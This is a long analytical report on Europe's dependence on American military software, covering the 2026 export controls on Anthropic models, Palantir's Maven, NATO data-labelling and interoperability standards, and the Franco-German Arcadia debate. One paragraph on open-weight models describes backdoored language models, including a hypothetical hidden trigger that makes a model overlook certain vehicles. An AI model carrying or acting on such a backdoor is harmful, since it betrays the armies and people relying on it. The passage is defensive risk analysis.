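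On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Noqta (2026), a small technology site, reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if "circumstances change", though larger outlets do not seem to have reported this.

The order's legal basis was new. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also cites a pending bill in Congress that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the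 order.

European politicians reacted within days. A spokesman for the European Commission said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", Euronews reported. The liberal group in the European Parliament condemned the order on the eve of a debate on technological sovereignty that it had requested (Renew Europe's *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026)). The French AI and Digital Council said that the much-discussed "kill switch" had become real. On 16 June, in a video announcing the DGSI's break with Palantir, Lecornu said that France should not "depend on the goodwill of some partners", who could cut off access (Startmag's *Why even Paris is dropping the American Palantir for the French ChapsVision*).

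The Franco-German definition came out the next day, but a joint task force had been working on it for months, so it was not a response to the order. By the time the Defence and Security Council met on 17 July, Fable 5 had been back for more than two weeks.

The order is evidence that Washington can cut off allies as well as rivals, and without warning. Anthropic's wishes made no difference, so a supplier's promise never to abandon a customer means little if its government disagrees. But the order applied to new models accessed over the internet, not to Palantir or Maven, and few organisations could have come to depend on those models in three days. Even the French Council thinks a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services, such as office software and cloud hosting, is unlikely. It cites the narrower case of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, who has lost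 access to American digital services because of US sanctions.

### Palantir's answer, tested on isolated servers

Palantir replies that customers can use its software and remain sovereign. Pierre Lucotte, deputy chief executive of Palantir France, told Bloomberg, "I don't think Palantir and sovereignty are incompatible." The company's entry in the German lobby register says that customers process their own data under their own rules and can check for themselves that it is secure (Bundestag (2026)). Karp says they can already switch between AI models, according to CX Today. Palantir has also published a nine-point manifesto on X that urges institutions to keep their data and control the weights of their models, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. The Next Web's *Palantir’s ‘AI sovereignty’ manifesto is a war on how AI makes money* points out that the manifesto is also an advertisement,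 since Palantir sells software that runs on customers' own systems, including those cut off from outside networks.

Such isolated systems are the best test of Palantir's answer. Suppose a European army runs Palantir's software on its own servers, with its own technicians and no internet connection. Palantir then has no ordinary way to read the data, and American investigators can demand little from it under the CLOUD Act because it neither holds nor controls that data. Nobody can send a shutdown command either. The licence might still expire on a set date, but the army could check for this by setting the clock forward on a test copy.

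The army would still depend on updates. Someone has to bring each new version in on a disk, and Washington could forbid the delivery. It would not need the novel legal theory it used against Anthropic, because sending software abroad is an ordinary export. Because the system is isolated, the old version would keep working, but after a few months it might not read data from a new drone, and after a few years it might no longer exchange data properly with the versions allies use. An army could probably fight for several weeks without updates, but it might not be able to sustain a war lasting years.

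Isolation does not help with the last two questions. The army still cannot change closed code, and its staff, records and workflows are as tied to Palantir as before. Palantir's answer is therefore strong on who reads the data, fairly good on sudden shutdowns, and weak on independence from American law and on replacing the software. Prospect reports that Louis Mosley, who runs the company's British business, told MPs that Palantir does not "pick and choose" among government policies. That may reassure a government afraid that Palantir will withdraw over moral objections, but it cannot bind the White House.

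### A French system in Germany

If Germany used Arcadia, it would be less exposed to American law but more exposed to French law. The civilian definition would count a French supplier as sovereign in Germany because its top holding company is in the EU. But France controls exports of war material. A future French government could delay an update or refuse to let French engineers support a German operation, which worries officials in Berlin.

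European allies have used such powers against each other before. In 2018 Germany halted arms exports to Saudi Arabia after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. The halt also held up British and French sales of weapons with German parts.

Germany could solve most of the problem with a contract that gave it the complete source code, the right to change it and the tools to turn it into a working program. German engineers could then maintain Arcadia without French help, but they would have to practise, because a team that has never built the software from its source code is unlikely to manage it during a crisis. Germany would be in a stronger position with an American supplier that offered the same terms than with a French one that kept its code secret.

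American law could still apply to a European alternative. A European defence group with a large business in the United States may be subject to US jurisdiction, and its product may contain American components that need an export licence.

### Nvidia chips and foreign models

Those components include the chips. France fully controls its defence supercomputer, ASGARD, but the machine runs on chips from the American company Nvidia. RSIS's *France's Military AI Ambitions* (2026), a commentary from a research school in Singapore, calls the French approach "bounded sovereignty", meaning that France controls how it operates its systems but does not try to make everything itself. In a spring 2026 report on such dependencies, two French members of parliament, François Cormier-Bouligeon and Aurélien Saintoul, found that the armed forces have used Microsoft software since 2008 and that ten foreign suppliers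 account for 85 per cent of their computer purchases, according to Theatrum Belli's *Les dépendances militaires de la France vis-à-vis de l'étranger (rapport parlementaire)*.

Chips create a different kind of dependence from a cloud service because the buyer has physical possession of them. Nvidia says that its chips have no kill switch, and a supercomputer without an internet connection would be hard to disable from abroad in any case. Washington could still block future deliveries. If 5 per cent of the chips in a machine failed each year and France could not replace them, about 86 per cent would still work after three years. France could also stockpile spares. It would lose more from being unable to buy faster chips while others could. Europe does not yet have a substitute for Nvidia's best products, so a wholly European Arcadia would have to do without much of its AI.

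Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A foreign developer can stop publishing new versions but cannot recall a copy that an army has already saved. The French defence ministry's GenIAI platform, which has more than 100,000 users, runs language models on the ministry's secure internal network and could run a foreign open-weight model the same way. No data would leave the network, and a later export order would not stop the model. In these two respects, a downloaded Chinese model is safer than an American one that the army can reach only through the internet.

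AI models are hard to inspect, even when engineers can look at every weight, because the weights are billions of numbers and nobody can yet read from them everything a model might do. Researchers have trained models that behave normally until the input contains a particular phrase, then produce harmful output. A hostile developer could hide a similar trigger that made a model overlook a certain type of vehicle, and the army might not find it with ordinary tests. The army could limit the damage by using such a model only for low-risk tasks, such as summarising public documents, or by keeping a second model ready. Models are among the easier parts of a platform to replace, as the Pentagon showed when it removed Claude from Maven.

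### When dependence is the better choice

Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Europe would have to spend about $3 trillion over ten years on data centres, cloud services, AI and other technologies to become completely independent of American and Asian suppliers. Most of that would be for civilian use, so the estimate is a poor guide to the price of Arcadia, but it explains why even France accepts American chips.

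A weaker system is also a disadvantage every day it is in use, whereas a cut-off may never happen. Richard Barrons, a retired general who led Britain's strategic command centre, said it would be "crazy" to exclude Palantir and give up world-leading capabilities. Michał Matlak, who directs a Polish think tank, wants European countries to develop their own systems but says Poland cannot give up tools proven in war. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) warns that Europe's wider economy could likewise lose access to state-of-the-art technology if it shuts out foreign suppliers. The Decoder reported that, after the Anthropic order, some European researchers argued that the continent cannot compete and should instead secure access through contracts and trade policy.

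The choice between a European and an American platform depends partly on how likely a cut-off is and how much damage it would do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the European platform is 20 per cent less effective, and that a cut-off in a crisis would remove 80 per cent of the American platform's effectiveness. The European platform is then the better choice if the chance of a cut-off is above 20/80, or 25 per cent. If the army runs the American software on its own isolated servers, so that a cut-off removes only 30 per cent of its effectiveness, the threshold rises to 20/30, or 67 per cent, so good safeguards strengthen the case for staying with a foreign supplier.

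The chance of a cut-off depends on the kind of crisis. If Russia attacked NATO and American troops were fighting beside Europeans, Washington would damage its own war effort by disabling the allies' Maven. Sharing one system might also strengthen the alliance, because staffs could exchange plans more easily. The risk would be much higher if European countries began an operation that Washington opposed, or had to defend themselves after an American withdrawal. Maven is therefore a reasonable choice for people who expect the first kind of war, but those preparing for the second have good reason to pay for an alternative. Even without a cut-off, the possibility of one could give Washington influence over a European decision.

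Britain has depended on the United States in a similar way for decades. It says it can fire its Trident nuclear missiles without American permission, but the missiles come from a shared stock that the United States maintains. Without American support, Britain's deterrent would decline over time. Britain has accepted this risk in return for a cheaper weapon, while France built its own missiles.

The calculation also assumes that the gap between the two platforms is fixed, but software improves through use. Loïc Mougeolle, the chief executive of Comand AI, admits that European military software is not yet world-class, but says that a country misses an opportunity every time it uses a non-European product. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but if every army waits until a European platform is as good as Maven, its developers will never get the users they need to make it that good. One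 solution is for armies to give the European platform some real work early on and keep the American one for tasks where a failure would kill people.

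## Data-centric security and exchange with NATO systems

An army that runs a European platform alongside Maven has to move data between the two without letting every user of either system see all of it. Data-centric security addresses this problem by protecting each piece of data with labels, encryption and access rules, rather than protecting only the network that carries it. Clause (h) lists this technology first, ahead of AI and cloud services.

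### Guarding the data as well as the network

The older approach to security protects the edge of a network. A headquarters separates its secret network from the internet, controls who can log in and inspects whatever crosses the boundary. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke of NATO's Maven team described the weakness of this approach to SIGNAL Media: "once you're past that wall, you have access to everything".

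This also makes selective sharing awkward. If France wants to show an image to Germany but not to the other 30 allies, it has to keep the image off NATO's common network or use a separate one. NATO calls its separate networks "Coloured Clouds" and expects to need fewer of them once it has data-centric security, according to the design for its digital backbone (NATO, 2024). The protections around networks would stay, and protection of the data itself would be added.

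Data-centric security starts with a label that software can read. NATO defines these labels in standardisation agreement (STANAG) 4774. A white paper by Isode (2026), which makes military messaging software, includes a sample label from a NATO exercise. The label contains the security policy, the classification (SECRET), the country that may receive the data (Australia), and the creation and review dates.

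A label is little use if someone can remove or alter it, so a related standard, STANAG 4778, covers how to bind it to the data. NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017) describes consistent binding as a necessary step towards trust between partners who share information. The strongest form uses a digital signature. The sender's software computes a short fingerprint from the image and the label together, then signs it with a secret key. If anyone changes a pixel in the image or a letter in the label, the fingerprint will no longer match the signed one.

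The sender can also encrypt the data so a stolen copy is unreadable. When someone asks to open the data, software compares the label with that person's attributes, such as nationality and security clearance, and releases the decryption key only if the rules allow it.

### A Polish officer requests a French image

In a hypothetical example, a French drone photographs a bridge. An analyst labels the image SECRET, releasable only to France and Germany, and stores an encrypted copy on a server that a NATO headquarters can reach. A Polish officer at the headquarters requests the image.

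| Check | What the software compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The officer's login with the headquarters' list of users | Pass: a Polish officer, cleared for SECRET |
| Binding | The signature with the image and its label | Pass: both are unchanged |
| Classification | SECRET image, SECRET clearance | Pass |
| Release | France and Germany on the label, Poland in the officer's attributes | Fail |
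| Key | The result of the earlier checks | Refused: the image stays encrypted |

A German officer at the next desk with the same clearance would pass every check and see the image of the bridge. If only the network's edge were protected, the Polish officer could probably open the image too. If someone added Poland to the label, the binding check would fail.

The officer may not even learn that the image exists. Another NATO standard, STANAG 5636, covers the descriptions that let users search for data, and producers decide under it how easy their data should be to find. The officer can ask for the image if France makes its description visible, but otherwise may plan an attack across the bridge without knowing that a recent image of it exists.

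The method depends on sensible labels. An analyst who fears blame for a leak has good reason to choose a restrictive one, and the software will enforce it even when an ally urgently needs the image. Encryption also cannot stop the German officer from photographing the screen. If Arcadia's field servers have to fetch keys from Paris, a command post that loses its connection cannot open new images. Storing the keys at each post would avoid this, but an enemy who captures a server might obtain them.

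Merged data is harder to label than a single image. Suppose the software combines the drone's sighting of a truck, which only France and Germany may see, with a radar report that every ally may see. The merged position reveals something about the drone image, so the cautious rule is to restrict that position to France and Germany too. With the sensor errors used earlier, French and German officers would see the truck's position to within about 45 metres, while the Polish officer would see only the radar position, with a typical error of 100 metres.

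### Federated Mission Networking

Labels control who may see data, but the systems must also be able to exchange it. Federated Mission Networking (FMN) is NATO's framework of common standards for connecting national command systems. It grew out of the network the allies built for the war in Afghanistan. NATO's governing council approved FMN in January 2015, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *What is FMN?* (2023). FMN is meant to let forces work together from "Day Zero" of an operation, instead of spending the first months connecting their computers.

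FMN members maintain a shared set of standards, procedures and templates, which they use to set up a separate network for each operation or exercise. Countries keep control of their own systems but agree to follow the common rules where those systems connect.

NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Federated Mission Networking* also sets out different levels at which they can take part. A country with a full command system brings its own infrastructure and all the essential services. Another may bring infrastructure but rely on partners for some services, and a "hosted user" brings neither infrastructure nor services. A small ally could therefore join a French-led operation without buying Arcadia or a similar system.

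NATO issues the standards in successive versions called spirals. Spiral 4 applies to missions between 2025 and 2027. In a procurement document for its deployable communications, NATO (2025) warns that failing to meet the spiral requirements reduces its ability to command the forces assigned to it.

FMN only partly overlaps with data-centric security. In its backbone design, NATO describes exchange under FMN as happening within one network, on the older, network-centric model. It lists data-centric sharing separately, as a way to pass encrypted data between networks. A system could therefore conform to FMN without protecting each image in the way described above, and good labels alone would not be enough for it to conform.

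### What each side claims

In June 2026 General Justel said that Arcadia was designed to comply with FMN standards and that Maven had not integrated FMN's requirements. Palantir told Ruitenberg that Maven was "compliant with the principles of FMN" and that the company was working with NATO towards official certification. Both statements about Maven could be true, since a product can follow a framework's principles without meeting all its detailed requirements. Similarly, Arcadia could be designed to comply with FMN standards without yet meeting them.

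Palantir also said that Maven had proven its compliance with two NATO data security standards. These are presumably the standards for labels and binding, since Rozouvan reports that Colonel David, who runs NATO's Maven team, named both on social media that month. Palantir fairly calls the two standards "key building blocks" of FMN, but that does not amount to certification.

The usual route to a certificate begins at CWIX, the exercise where France planned to try out Arcadia. Quwa's *HAVELSAN Clears NATO FMN Spiral 4 Interoperability Tests at CWIX 2026* (2026) reports that four products from HAVELSAN, a Turkish software company, passed the tests there and then entered the certification process. The article's summary already calls them "certified", so similar headlines about Arcadia or Maven would need checking. Attendance is even weaker evidence of certification, because a system can be shown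 at CWIX without being officially tested. According to Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* (2025), NATO planned to demonstrate Maven there in 2025 but not to test it officially, for unspecified technical reasons.

| | NATO's version of Maven | Arcadia |
|---|---|---|
| NATO labels and binding | Compliant, according to Colonel David | No detailed public claim |
| FMN standards | Follows the "principles", according to Palantir | Designed to comply, according to General Justel |
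| FMN certificate announced by early December 2026 | None known | None known |
| Security approval for NATO's classified network | Yes, since June 2026 | None known |

The security approval in the last row means that NATO considers Maven safe to run on its classified network. It is not an FMN certificate, and it does not show that Maven can exchange data with every conforming national system. Maven reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June, but that does not show that it is certified either. David's team was still pursuing FMN certification that month, and the Joint Warfare Centre does not mention a certificate in its announcement of the milestone.

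Maven does exchange data with other systems. David said in June that his team had integrated 15 of them in less than a year, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026). But connecting systems one at a time takes special work for each new one, which a common standard would avoid. Lubecke defends the one-at-a-time method, saying that FMN has made "incremental, really hard progress" for a decade while the Maven team reaches milestones in days or weeks.

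*Can Europe Escape Palantir?*, from the newsletter The Wald Brief, describes Artemis, the predecessor of France's Arcadia, as "NATO-compliant and therefore interoperable". The newsletter cites no certificate, and Arcadia would need its own even if Artemis had one.

### Messages, pictures and data models

Systems can interoperate to different degrees. At the most basic level, they exchange messages. For example, Arcadia sends a truck's position in an agreed format, and Maven converts it to its own. Sharing a picture requires more, because both headquarters must see the same trucks in the same places. Sharing a data model goes further, because a query or an application written for one system can work on the other.

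Two systems can exchange every message correctly and still show different pictures, a problem that testing only the transmission would not reveal. For example, a radar and a drone might each report a vehicle, with the reported positions 240 metres apart and a combined measurement error of 100 metres, so that the gap is 2.4 times the error. If Arcadia merges reports when this ratio is below 3 and Maven only when it is below 2 (both thresholds are invented), the French map shows one vehicle and the NATO map shows two. With ten such pairs of reports, French staff would count ten vehicles, while NATO staff would count twenty and might assign twice as many weapons.

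The two systems could avoid this by exchanging merged tracks instead of raw reports, but they would then risk counting the same evidence twice. For example, Arcadia might send Maven a track with an error of 100 metres, and Maven might later send it back under a new number. If the message does not include the original source, Arcadia may treat the returned track as an independent sighting. It would then average the two and reduce the stated error to 100/√2, or about 71 metres, although nobody has observed anything new. Recording the origin of every report and keeping that record through each translation would prevent this, but only if the common format has a place for it.

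A shared data model would remove much of this translation. Lubecke says NATO's Maven team wants to offer its own data model to the rest of the alliance. Allies that adopted it could connect to Maven more easily. But as more of them did, Arcadia would increasingly have to conform to a model developed around its competitor.

### What this means for the backbone

Common standards would let France use Arcadia, Germany use a system of its own and NATO keep Maven. If every pair of systems needs its own connection, three systems need three connections, ten need 45, and 32, one for each NATO member, would need 496. With a common standard, each system needs only one translator, so 32 systems would need 32. Three systems would still need three, so France, Germany and NATO alone would gain nothing by this count. The benefit comes from including other allies, which is a good reason to use NATO's standards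 instead of writing Franco-German ones.

Keeping two national platforms would still be expensive, because France and Germany would each pay for maps, fusion software, AI models, security tests and training. Under FMN's principles, participants should reuse what exists and "not duplicate", but two platforms could meet its technical standards without following that advice. Translation between them would also remain imperfect, because a common format carries only the information its members have agreed to include. Anything new in Arcadia might have to wait for a later version of the standard.

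NATO's design offers one way to interpret clause (h). NATO defines its own backbone as "a federation of networks and systems", including cloud services, and tells participants to use existing capabilities wherever possible. If France and Germany mean something similar, they could build shared services for identities, labels and keys and connect their national systems to them, without needing a joint platform. These services might also be useful to NATO, whose 2024 design left data-centric security largely to a later version.

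Standards can also preserve competition between suppliers. NATO's communications agency (NCIA) has awarded contracts for a new air command platform based on open standards to the American competitors Palantir and Anduril, and to Athea, the French joint venture behind Artemis.IA. According to NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of air command and control with key contract awards*, each company will install its product in NATO's systems for evaluation. Admiral Vandier argues that interoperable systems would allow countries to change suppliers later, though they would still have to rebuild their workflows.

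Palantir has offered to integrate with Arcadia and any other national system. The offer is probably sincere, since a connection would make it easier for France to work with NATO's Maven without removing Maven from any headquarters. Britain is already discussing how to connect its planned system to Maven. However, Palantir has not published terms for Arcadia, and a working connection would have to preserve the restrictions on the data as well as the data itself. A good early test would be to send the French image of the bridge from Arcadia to Maven and see whether the Polish officer is still refused access.

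## Why Germany hesitates over a French system

Common standards would let Germany exchange data with Arcadia without adopting it, and German officials seem to prefer that arrangement. They want a national platform, but by early December 2026 they had not announced which software it would use, so they were comparing a French prototype with a system that existed mainly as a plan.

### Why the Bundeswehr turned down Palantir

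In an April 2026 interview with the newspaper Handelsblatt, Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, head of the Bundeswehr's cyber command, ruled out a contract with Palantir for now. "I don't see that happening at all at the moment," he said (Burger, 2026, *Germany’s military shuns Palantir for now, cyber chief tells Handelsblatt*). Daum was interested in what the software could do, but called it "simply inconceivable at the moment" to give a company's staff access to the national database.

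Taken literally, this objection is to any outsider seeing the data, so it would apply equally to a French or German supplier whose engineers needed to log in. osna.fm's *German Military Rejects Palantir, Pivots to Domestic and European Tech* reports Palantir's reply that customers can install and run its software without any Palantir staff on site. The Bundeswehr could have tested this claim by having its own technicians run a copy for a few months, but there is no sign that it did.

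Staff access was probably not the only reason. Harici's *German military rejects Palantir partnership over data sovereignty concerns* describes Palantir's political profile as a main source of hesitation in Berlin. Defence minister Boris Pistorius had already worried about Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel's minority stake in Stark Defence, a German drone maker. The ministry approved Stark's contract only after receiving assurances that Thiel had no operational authority there.

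Germany still benefits from Maven, because it uses intelligence that NATO and some allies produce with the platform. A German system would therefore have to read Maven's output from the start, even if the Bundeswehr never bought a licence.

### Three candidates, then thirty

In April the Bundeswehr had a shortlist of three companies: Almato, a Stuttgart subsidiary of the IT group Datagroup; Orcrist, a Berlin start-up; and ChapsVision from Paris. They were competing to supply software that combines information from separate databases, as part of a private cloud for the armed forces. The Bundeswehr planned to test their products over the summer and award a contract by the end of the year. Neither test results nor an award appears to be public yet.

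In September, Daum spoke of 30 offers for software that uses AI to evaluate battlefield data in real time. The Bundeswehr was still conducting a market survey, which finds out what companies can supply before an authority commits to anything. Most of the companies were German, including the sensor maker Hensoldt, which works with the defence company Helsing, and ChapsVision was among the few foreign firms, according to *Bundeswehr plant 2027 Einführung von Palantir-Alternative*. Daum would not name a price, saying only that it should stay within a realistic range.

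The April and September reports most likely describe two procurements, one for the cloud and one for the battlefield, because the Bundeswehr is unlikely to have expanded a single search from three candidates to 30 in less than five months. News reports often treat the two procurements as one search for a "Palantir alternative", and the two products would eventually have to work together.

The Straits Times' *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027* (2026) reports that Daum expected a prototype of the battlefield system in the second quarter of 2027 and full implementation in 2028. TNW's *Germany is evaluating 30 AI tools for its military* puts the prototype 18 months away, but the second quarter of 2027 was only seven to ten months off. The article argues more convincingly that Palantir sells its functions as a single product, while Germany may have to combine tools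 from several companies, a stage at which military software projects often struggle.

By mid-November the Bundeswehr had shortlisted a handful of products. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that none would match Palantir's capabilities, but that they would be good enough and should achieve about 80 per cent of what is needed within a year (The Jerusalem Post's *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*). How useful 80 per cent would be depends on what is missing. If functions were missing at random, a task that needed five of them would have all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Staff might hardly notice the gaps if the Bundeswehr postponed only functions they rarely use.

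Helsing wants to move faster and said it could deliver a first version of Clarity, its new intelligence software, to the German brigade in Lithuania within months, InternetUA reports. The brigade's need is unusually urgent because it would probably be among the first German units to fight in a war with Russia. But the Bundeswehr does not seem to have ordered the software.

### The unnamed "comparable German solutions"

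Several German products could fit the phrase in clause (h) of the July declaration. Almato and Orcrist offer software for joining databases, which is comparable to one layer of Arcadia but perhaps not to all of it. Clarity seems closer to Arcadia in purpose, though Helsing did not present it until four months after the declaration.

The most likely candidate is a government project, the Bundeswehr's "data-integration platform", which German officials mention in internal notes that leaked in September. Almost nothing about it is public. Like Arcadia, it is a state programme that companies would supply, and the officials were anxious to protect it. If the negotiators meant this platform, the declaration paired a French prototype with a German plan for which the Bundeswehr had not yet chosen the software. The vague wording would then have helped Berlin by leaving room for a system that Germany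 could not yet name.

### What the leaked notes contain

Chris Lunday and Laura Kayali of Politico reported on the notes on 3 September 2026. TNW, which summarised their article, had not seen the documents, and the German defence ministry declined to comment. Outsiders therefore know only a few passages, and not any arguments that may surround them.

The officials worried that Germany would exchange its dependence on an American company for dependence on French ones. They wrote that "engagement with Arcadia must not undermine national efforts" to build a sovereign platform. They also accepted that Germany would have to share information with Arcadia, the French system, so that any platform Germany built later could work alongside it.

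Engaging with Arcadia could unintentionally undermine a German national project. Members of the Bundestag's budget committee might ask why Germany should pay for two platforms. German staff who tried Arcadia in joint exercises might also get used to it and not want to switch when the German platform arrived.

The officials' complaint about suppliers is less convincing. They said that Arcadia's data and technology came exclusively from French defence companies, and listed the four partners in the trial. But one of the four, Airbus, also has a large German defence business and represented German and Spanish industry in the joint fighter project. The contracts for the finished platform were also still open. Alexandre Lahousse, deputy head of the DGA, said in November that Arcadia would have multiple suppliers. They could all be French, but the Danish company Systematic was competing.

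The Bundeswehr is also open to foreign software. It has considered ChapsVision in both of its searches, and the domestic intelligence service has reportedly chosen the company. In November, Germany announced a plan to develop Ukraine's DELTA command system further with Ukrainian partners and test it in the Bundeswehr, according to the defence news site hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr will ukrainisches Führungssystem DELTA testen* (2026).

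These choices suggest that the main problem with Arcadia is French government control. If the Bundeswehr buys from ChapsVision, it writes the requirements and can pick another supplier at the next tender. Arcadia belongs to the French defence ministry, which will put the needs of its own forces first. If the French army wanted a new function for its artillery and the German army wanted one for its brigade in Lithuania, a French official would decide which to develop first.

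Neither Merz nor Pistorius seems to have disclosed what they decided about Arcadia in their September talks. The Bundeswehr continued its own search afterwards, as the officials had wanted, but it had been searching before the talks too, so this is weak evidence of what the two men decided.

### Brussels and the €3.3 million

Arcadia would look less like a French national project if the European Commission had recognised it as a European Defence Project of Common Interest. This status is part of the European Defence Industry Programme, a €1.5 billion scheme that the EU adopted in December 2025. The status is for large joint projects that meet a military need shared by several member states and strengthen industry across the Union.

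According to the leaked notes, Brussels had initially set aside €3.3 million in grants for Arcadia, but the Commission then concluded that the project did not meet the criteria. France tried and failed to keep the money. The German officials recorded that France in particular had criticised the decision, "as expected". In the published passages, they did not say which criteria Arcadia had failed, and the Commission does not appear to have explained its decision publicly. The best available explanation is La Lettre's report that the choice of partners was too French.

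The grant itself matters little, because it would have covered less than 0.2 per cent of Arcadia's cost even if that were only €2 billion. Recognition would have mattered more, because it would have given other governments some assurance that they were joining a European project. France needs foreign partners to win that recognition, but Arcadia would attract them more easily if it already had it. German participation would be the most obvious solution, which gives Berlin some bargaining power if France applies again.

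### What broke up the joint fighter

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) had recently given German officials a reason to be careful about joint projects. France and Germany launched it in 2017, and Spain joined later. The project, worth roughly €100 billion, was to produce a new fighter by about 2040, together with drones and a "combat cloud" connecting aircraft, sensors and weapons.

DW's *Why are Europe's biggest defense projects in trouble?* (2026) describes two disputes that blocked the fighter. France wanted an aircraft that could land on a carrier and deliver nuclear weapons. Germany needed neither, since it has no carriers and is buying American F-35s for its role in NATO's nuclear sharing. The manufacturers also argued for years about leadership, the division of work and the transfer of technology. Dassault, which makes the Rafale, wanted clear leadership over the new aircraft, while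 Airbus wanted a larger role. Several attempts at mediation failed.

Explanations for the failure differed. Merz emphasised the military requirements and warned that if the two sides could not resolve them, "then we can't maintain the project". Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, described the fighter as a single blocked pillar that should not bring down the rest, and Airbus offered to support two separate aircraft. Reuters' *Franco-German defence cooperation under strain as Macron, Merz meet* (2026) attributes the end of the project to industrial rivalries. These explanations are compatible, since companies can more easily hold out for their own design when their governments want different aircraft.

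By 10 June the two countries had split over the fighter. At the Berlin air show that day, Merz said he wanted "a small number of genuinely relevant and executable projects" with France (Aviation Week's *German Chancellor Teases Defense Work With France After FCAS Split*). The defence ministers were to rework their cooperation around data networks (Reuters' *Germany's Merz says new Franco-German air defence data project to be outlined* (2026)). The common combat standard in the July declaration continues this idea.

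The defence expert Christian Mölling told DW that the combat cloud matters because Europe depends heavily on the United States in this field. The case for continued cooperation on FCAS is therefore strongest for the combat cloud, the part that resembles Arcadia.

### How far the comparison with software holds

Countries that share a fighter design must agree on physical compromises. An aircraft that lands on a carrier needs a stronger undercarriage and airframe, and the extra weight reduces the performance of every aircraft built to that design, including those that never go to sea. Software requires fewer such compromises, because France could add a module for its nuclear forces and Germany could leave it out. If the partnership broke down, each country could also keep a complete copy of the code, which is impossible with a half-finished prototype aircraft.

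The data model is an exception because everything else in the platform depends on it. A dispute over it could do as much damage as the dispute over the aircraft.

Suppose the French model assigns each vehicle to one headquarters, which alone may order a strike on it, while German planners want two headquarters to share that authority. Engineers would have to change the model and then every workflow that assumes a single headquarters, not just the screen.

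Software also requires more lasting agreement than aircraft do. An air force can fly a delivered aircraft for months without consulting its partner, but a shared software platform needs frequent updates, and the partners have to agree on what goes into each one. If France and Germany maintained separate versions, they could remain independent, but they would have to adapt every improvement for the other version, and after a few years the two might have little in common.

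The industrial conflict could return too. Thales wants to bid on every layer of Arcadia, which might leave German companies with as little influence as Airbus feared it would have under Dassault. France was to lead on the fighter and Germany on a tank under the 2017 bargain. Neither government has proposed a German-led project to balance a French lead in command software.

### The French case for a common system

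Germany would still depend on a foreign country, but French officials have a good argument that depending on France is different. France is a neighbour that would almost certainly be fighting the same war, so it would damage its own defence if it disabled a German headquarters. The EU's mutual assistance clause and the bilateral Aachen treaty of 2019 also commit the two countries to assist each other. In July, Germany agreed to support a French nuclear exercise with conventional forces. If Germany trusts France with part of Europe's nuclear deterrence, it would be strange not to trust it with software that shows the positions of military vehicles.

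German officials could reply that the French deterrent supplements NATO's, so Germany would still have American protection if France withdrew. A headquarters that ran only on Arcadia, however, might have no backup. Still, France is surely right that the two dependencies are unequal, and an official who equates them overstates the German case.

There is also an economic argument for a common system. Derk Boswijk, the Dutch state secretary for defence, told Reuters that Europe has a lot of knowledge of AI and decision-making, "but it's very fragmented, and that is the problem". If France and Germany build separate platforms, they will compete for the same few engineers with security clearances and pay twice for much of the same software. Smaller allies would have a choice of two European products, each with few users, and many might choose Maven instead. A single platform used by both armies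 would get twice as much criticism from its users and would probably improve faster.

France can also point out that its army has already tried Arcadia in large exercises, whereas the Bundeswehr was still surveying the market in September. The DGA planned to award at least some contracts by the end of 2026. Germany would have the most influence over the design before then. If it waits until Arcadia has been shown to work, it will have to accept decisions that others have made.

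Germany hesitates partly for industrial reasons. TNW reports that German companies received 90 per cent of Europe's defence technology funding last year, so the country has many potential suppliers. Its digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wants governments to give smaller firms serious contracts because the firms cannot grow without them. If Germany adopted Arcadia, these firms would lose the customer they most need, unless France admitted them to the project. Critics see such arguments as ordinary protectionism, but French officials who praise European sovereignty while proposing French suppliers can be suspected of the same motive.

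### Three ways to proceed

Germany could adopt Arcadia, build a shared core with France, or build its own platform and connect it to the French one. A shared core might contain the data model, the access rules and the software that exchanges tracks. Each country would then add its own maps, planning tools and links to secret databases.

| | Germany adopts Arcadia | Shared core, national modules | Two platforms, connected |
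|---|---|---|---|
| Control | France sets priorities unless Germany obtains the code and a vote | Joint decisions on the core, national decisions on the rest | Each country controls its own platform |
| Total cost | Lowest | In between | Highest |
| Speed | French field version planned for mid-2027, German version later | Probably slowest, since the two have not agreed on requirements | German prototype planned for spring 2027, full system for 2028 |
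| Exit | Difficult without the source code | Possible if both keep a full copy, but expensive | No partner to leave, but possible lock-in to a national supplier |

Suppose, for illustration, that a complete platform costs €1 billion, half for the core and half for national modules. Two separate platforms would cost €2 billion. An old rule of thumb in defence economics is that development costs rise with the square root of the number of partners, so a core for two countries would cost 1.41 times as much as a national one, or about €710 million. With two sets of modules, the total would be €1.71 billion, about 15 per cent less than two separate platforms. If Germany instead adopted Arcadia and spent €200 million on adapting it, the two countries would pay €1.2 billion between them.

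Under a companion rule, development time rises with the cube root of the number of partners, so a core that one country could build in two years would take two countries about two and a half. Both rules come from conventional weapons programmes and may fit software poorly, but they explain why sharing saves less than half the cost.

Germany would gain little time by adopting Arcadia. France plans to have a version ready for the field by mid-2027, about when Germany hopes to have a prototype. The French version should be more mature, but the Bundeswehr would still have to translate it, connect it to German databases and approve its security. That could easily take until 2028, when the German platform should also be ready. Arcadia would save more time if the German project fell behind, which could well happen because it has to combine several companies' tools.

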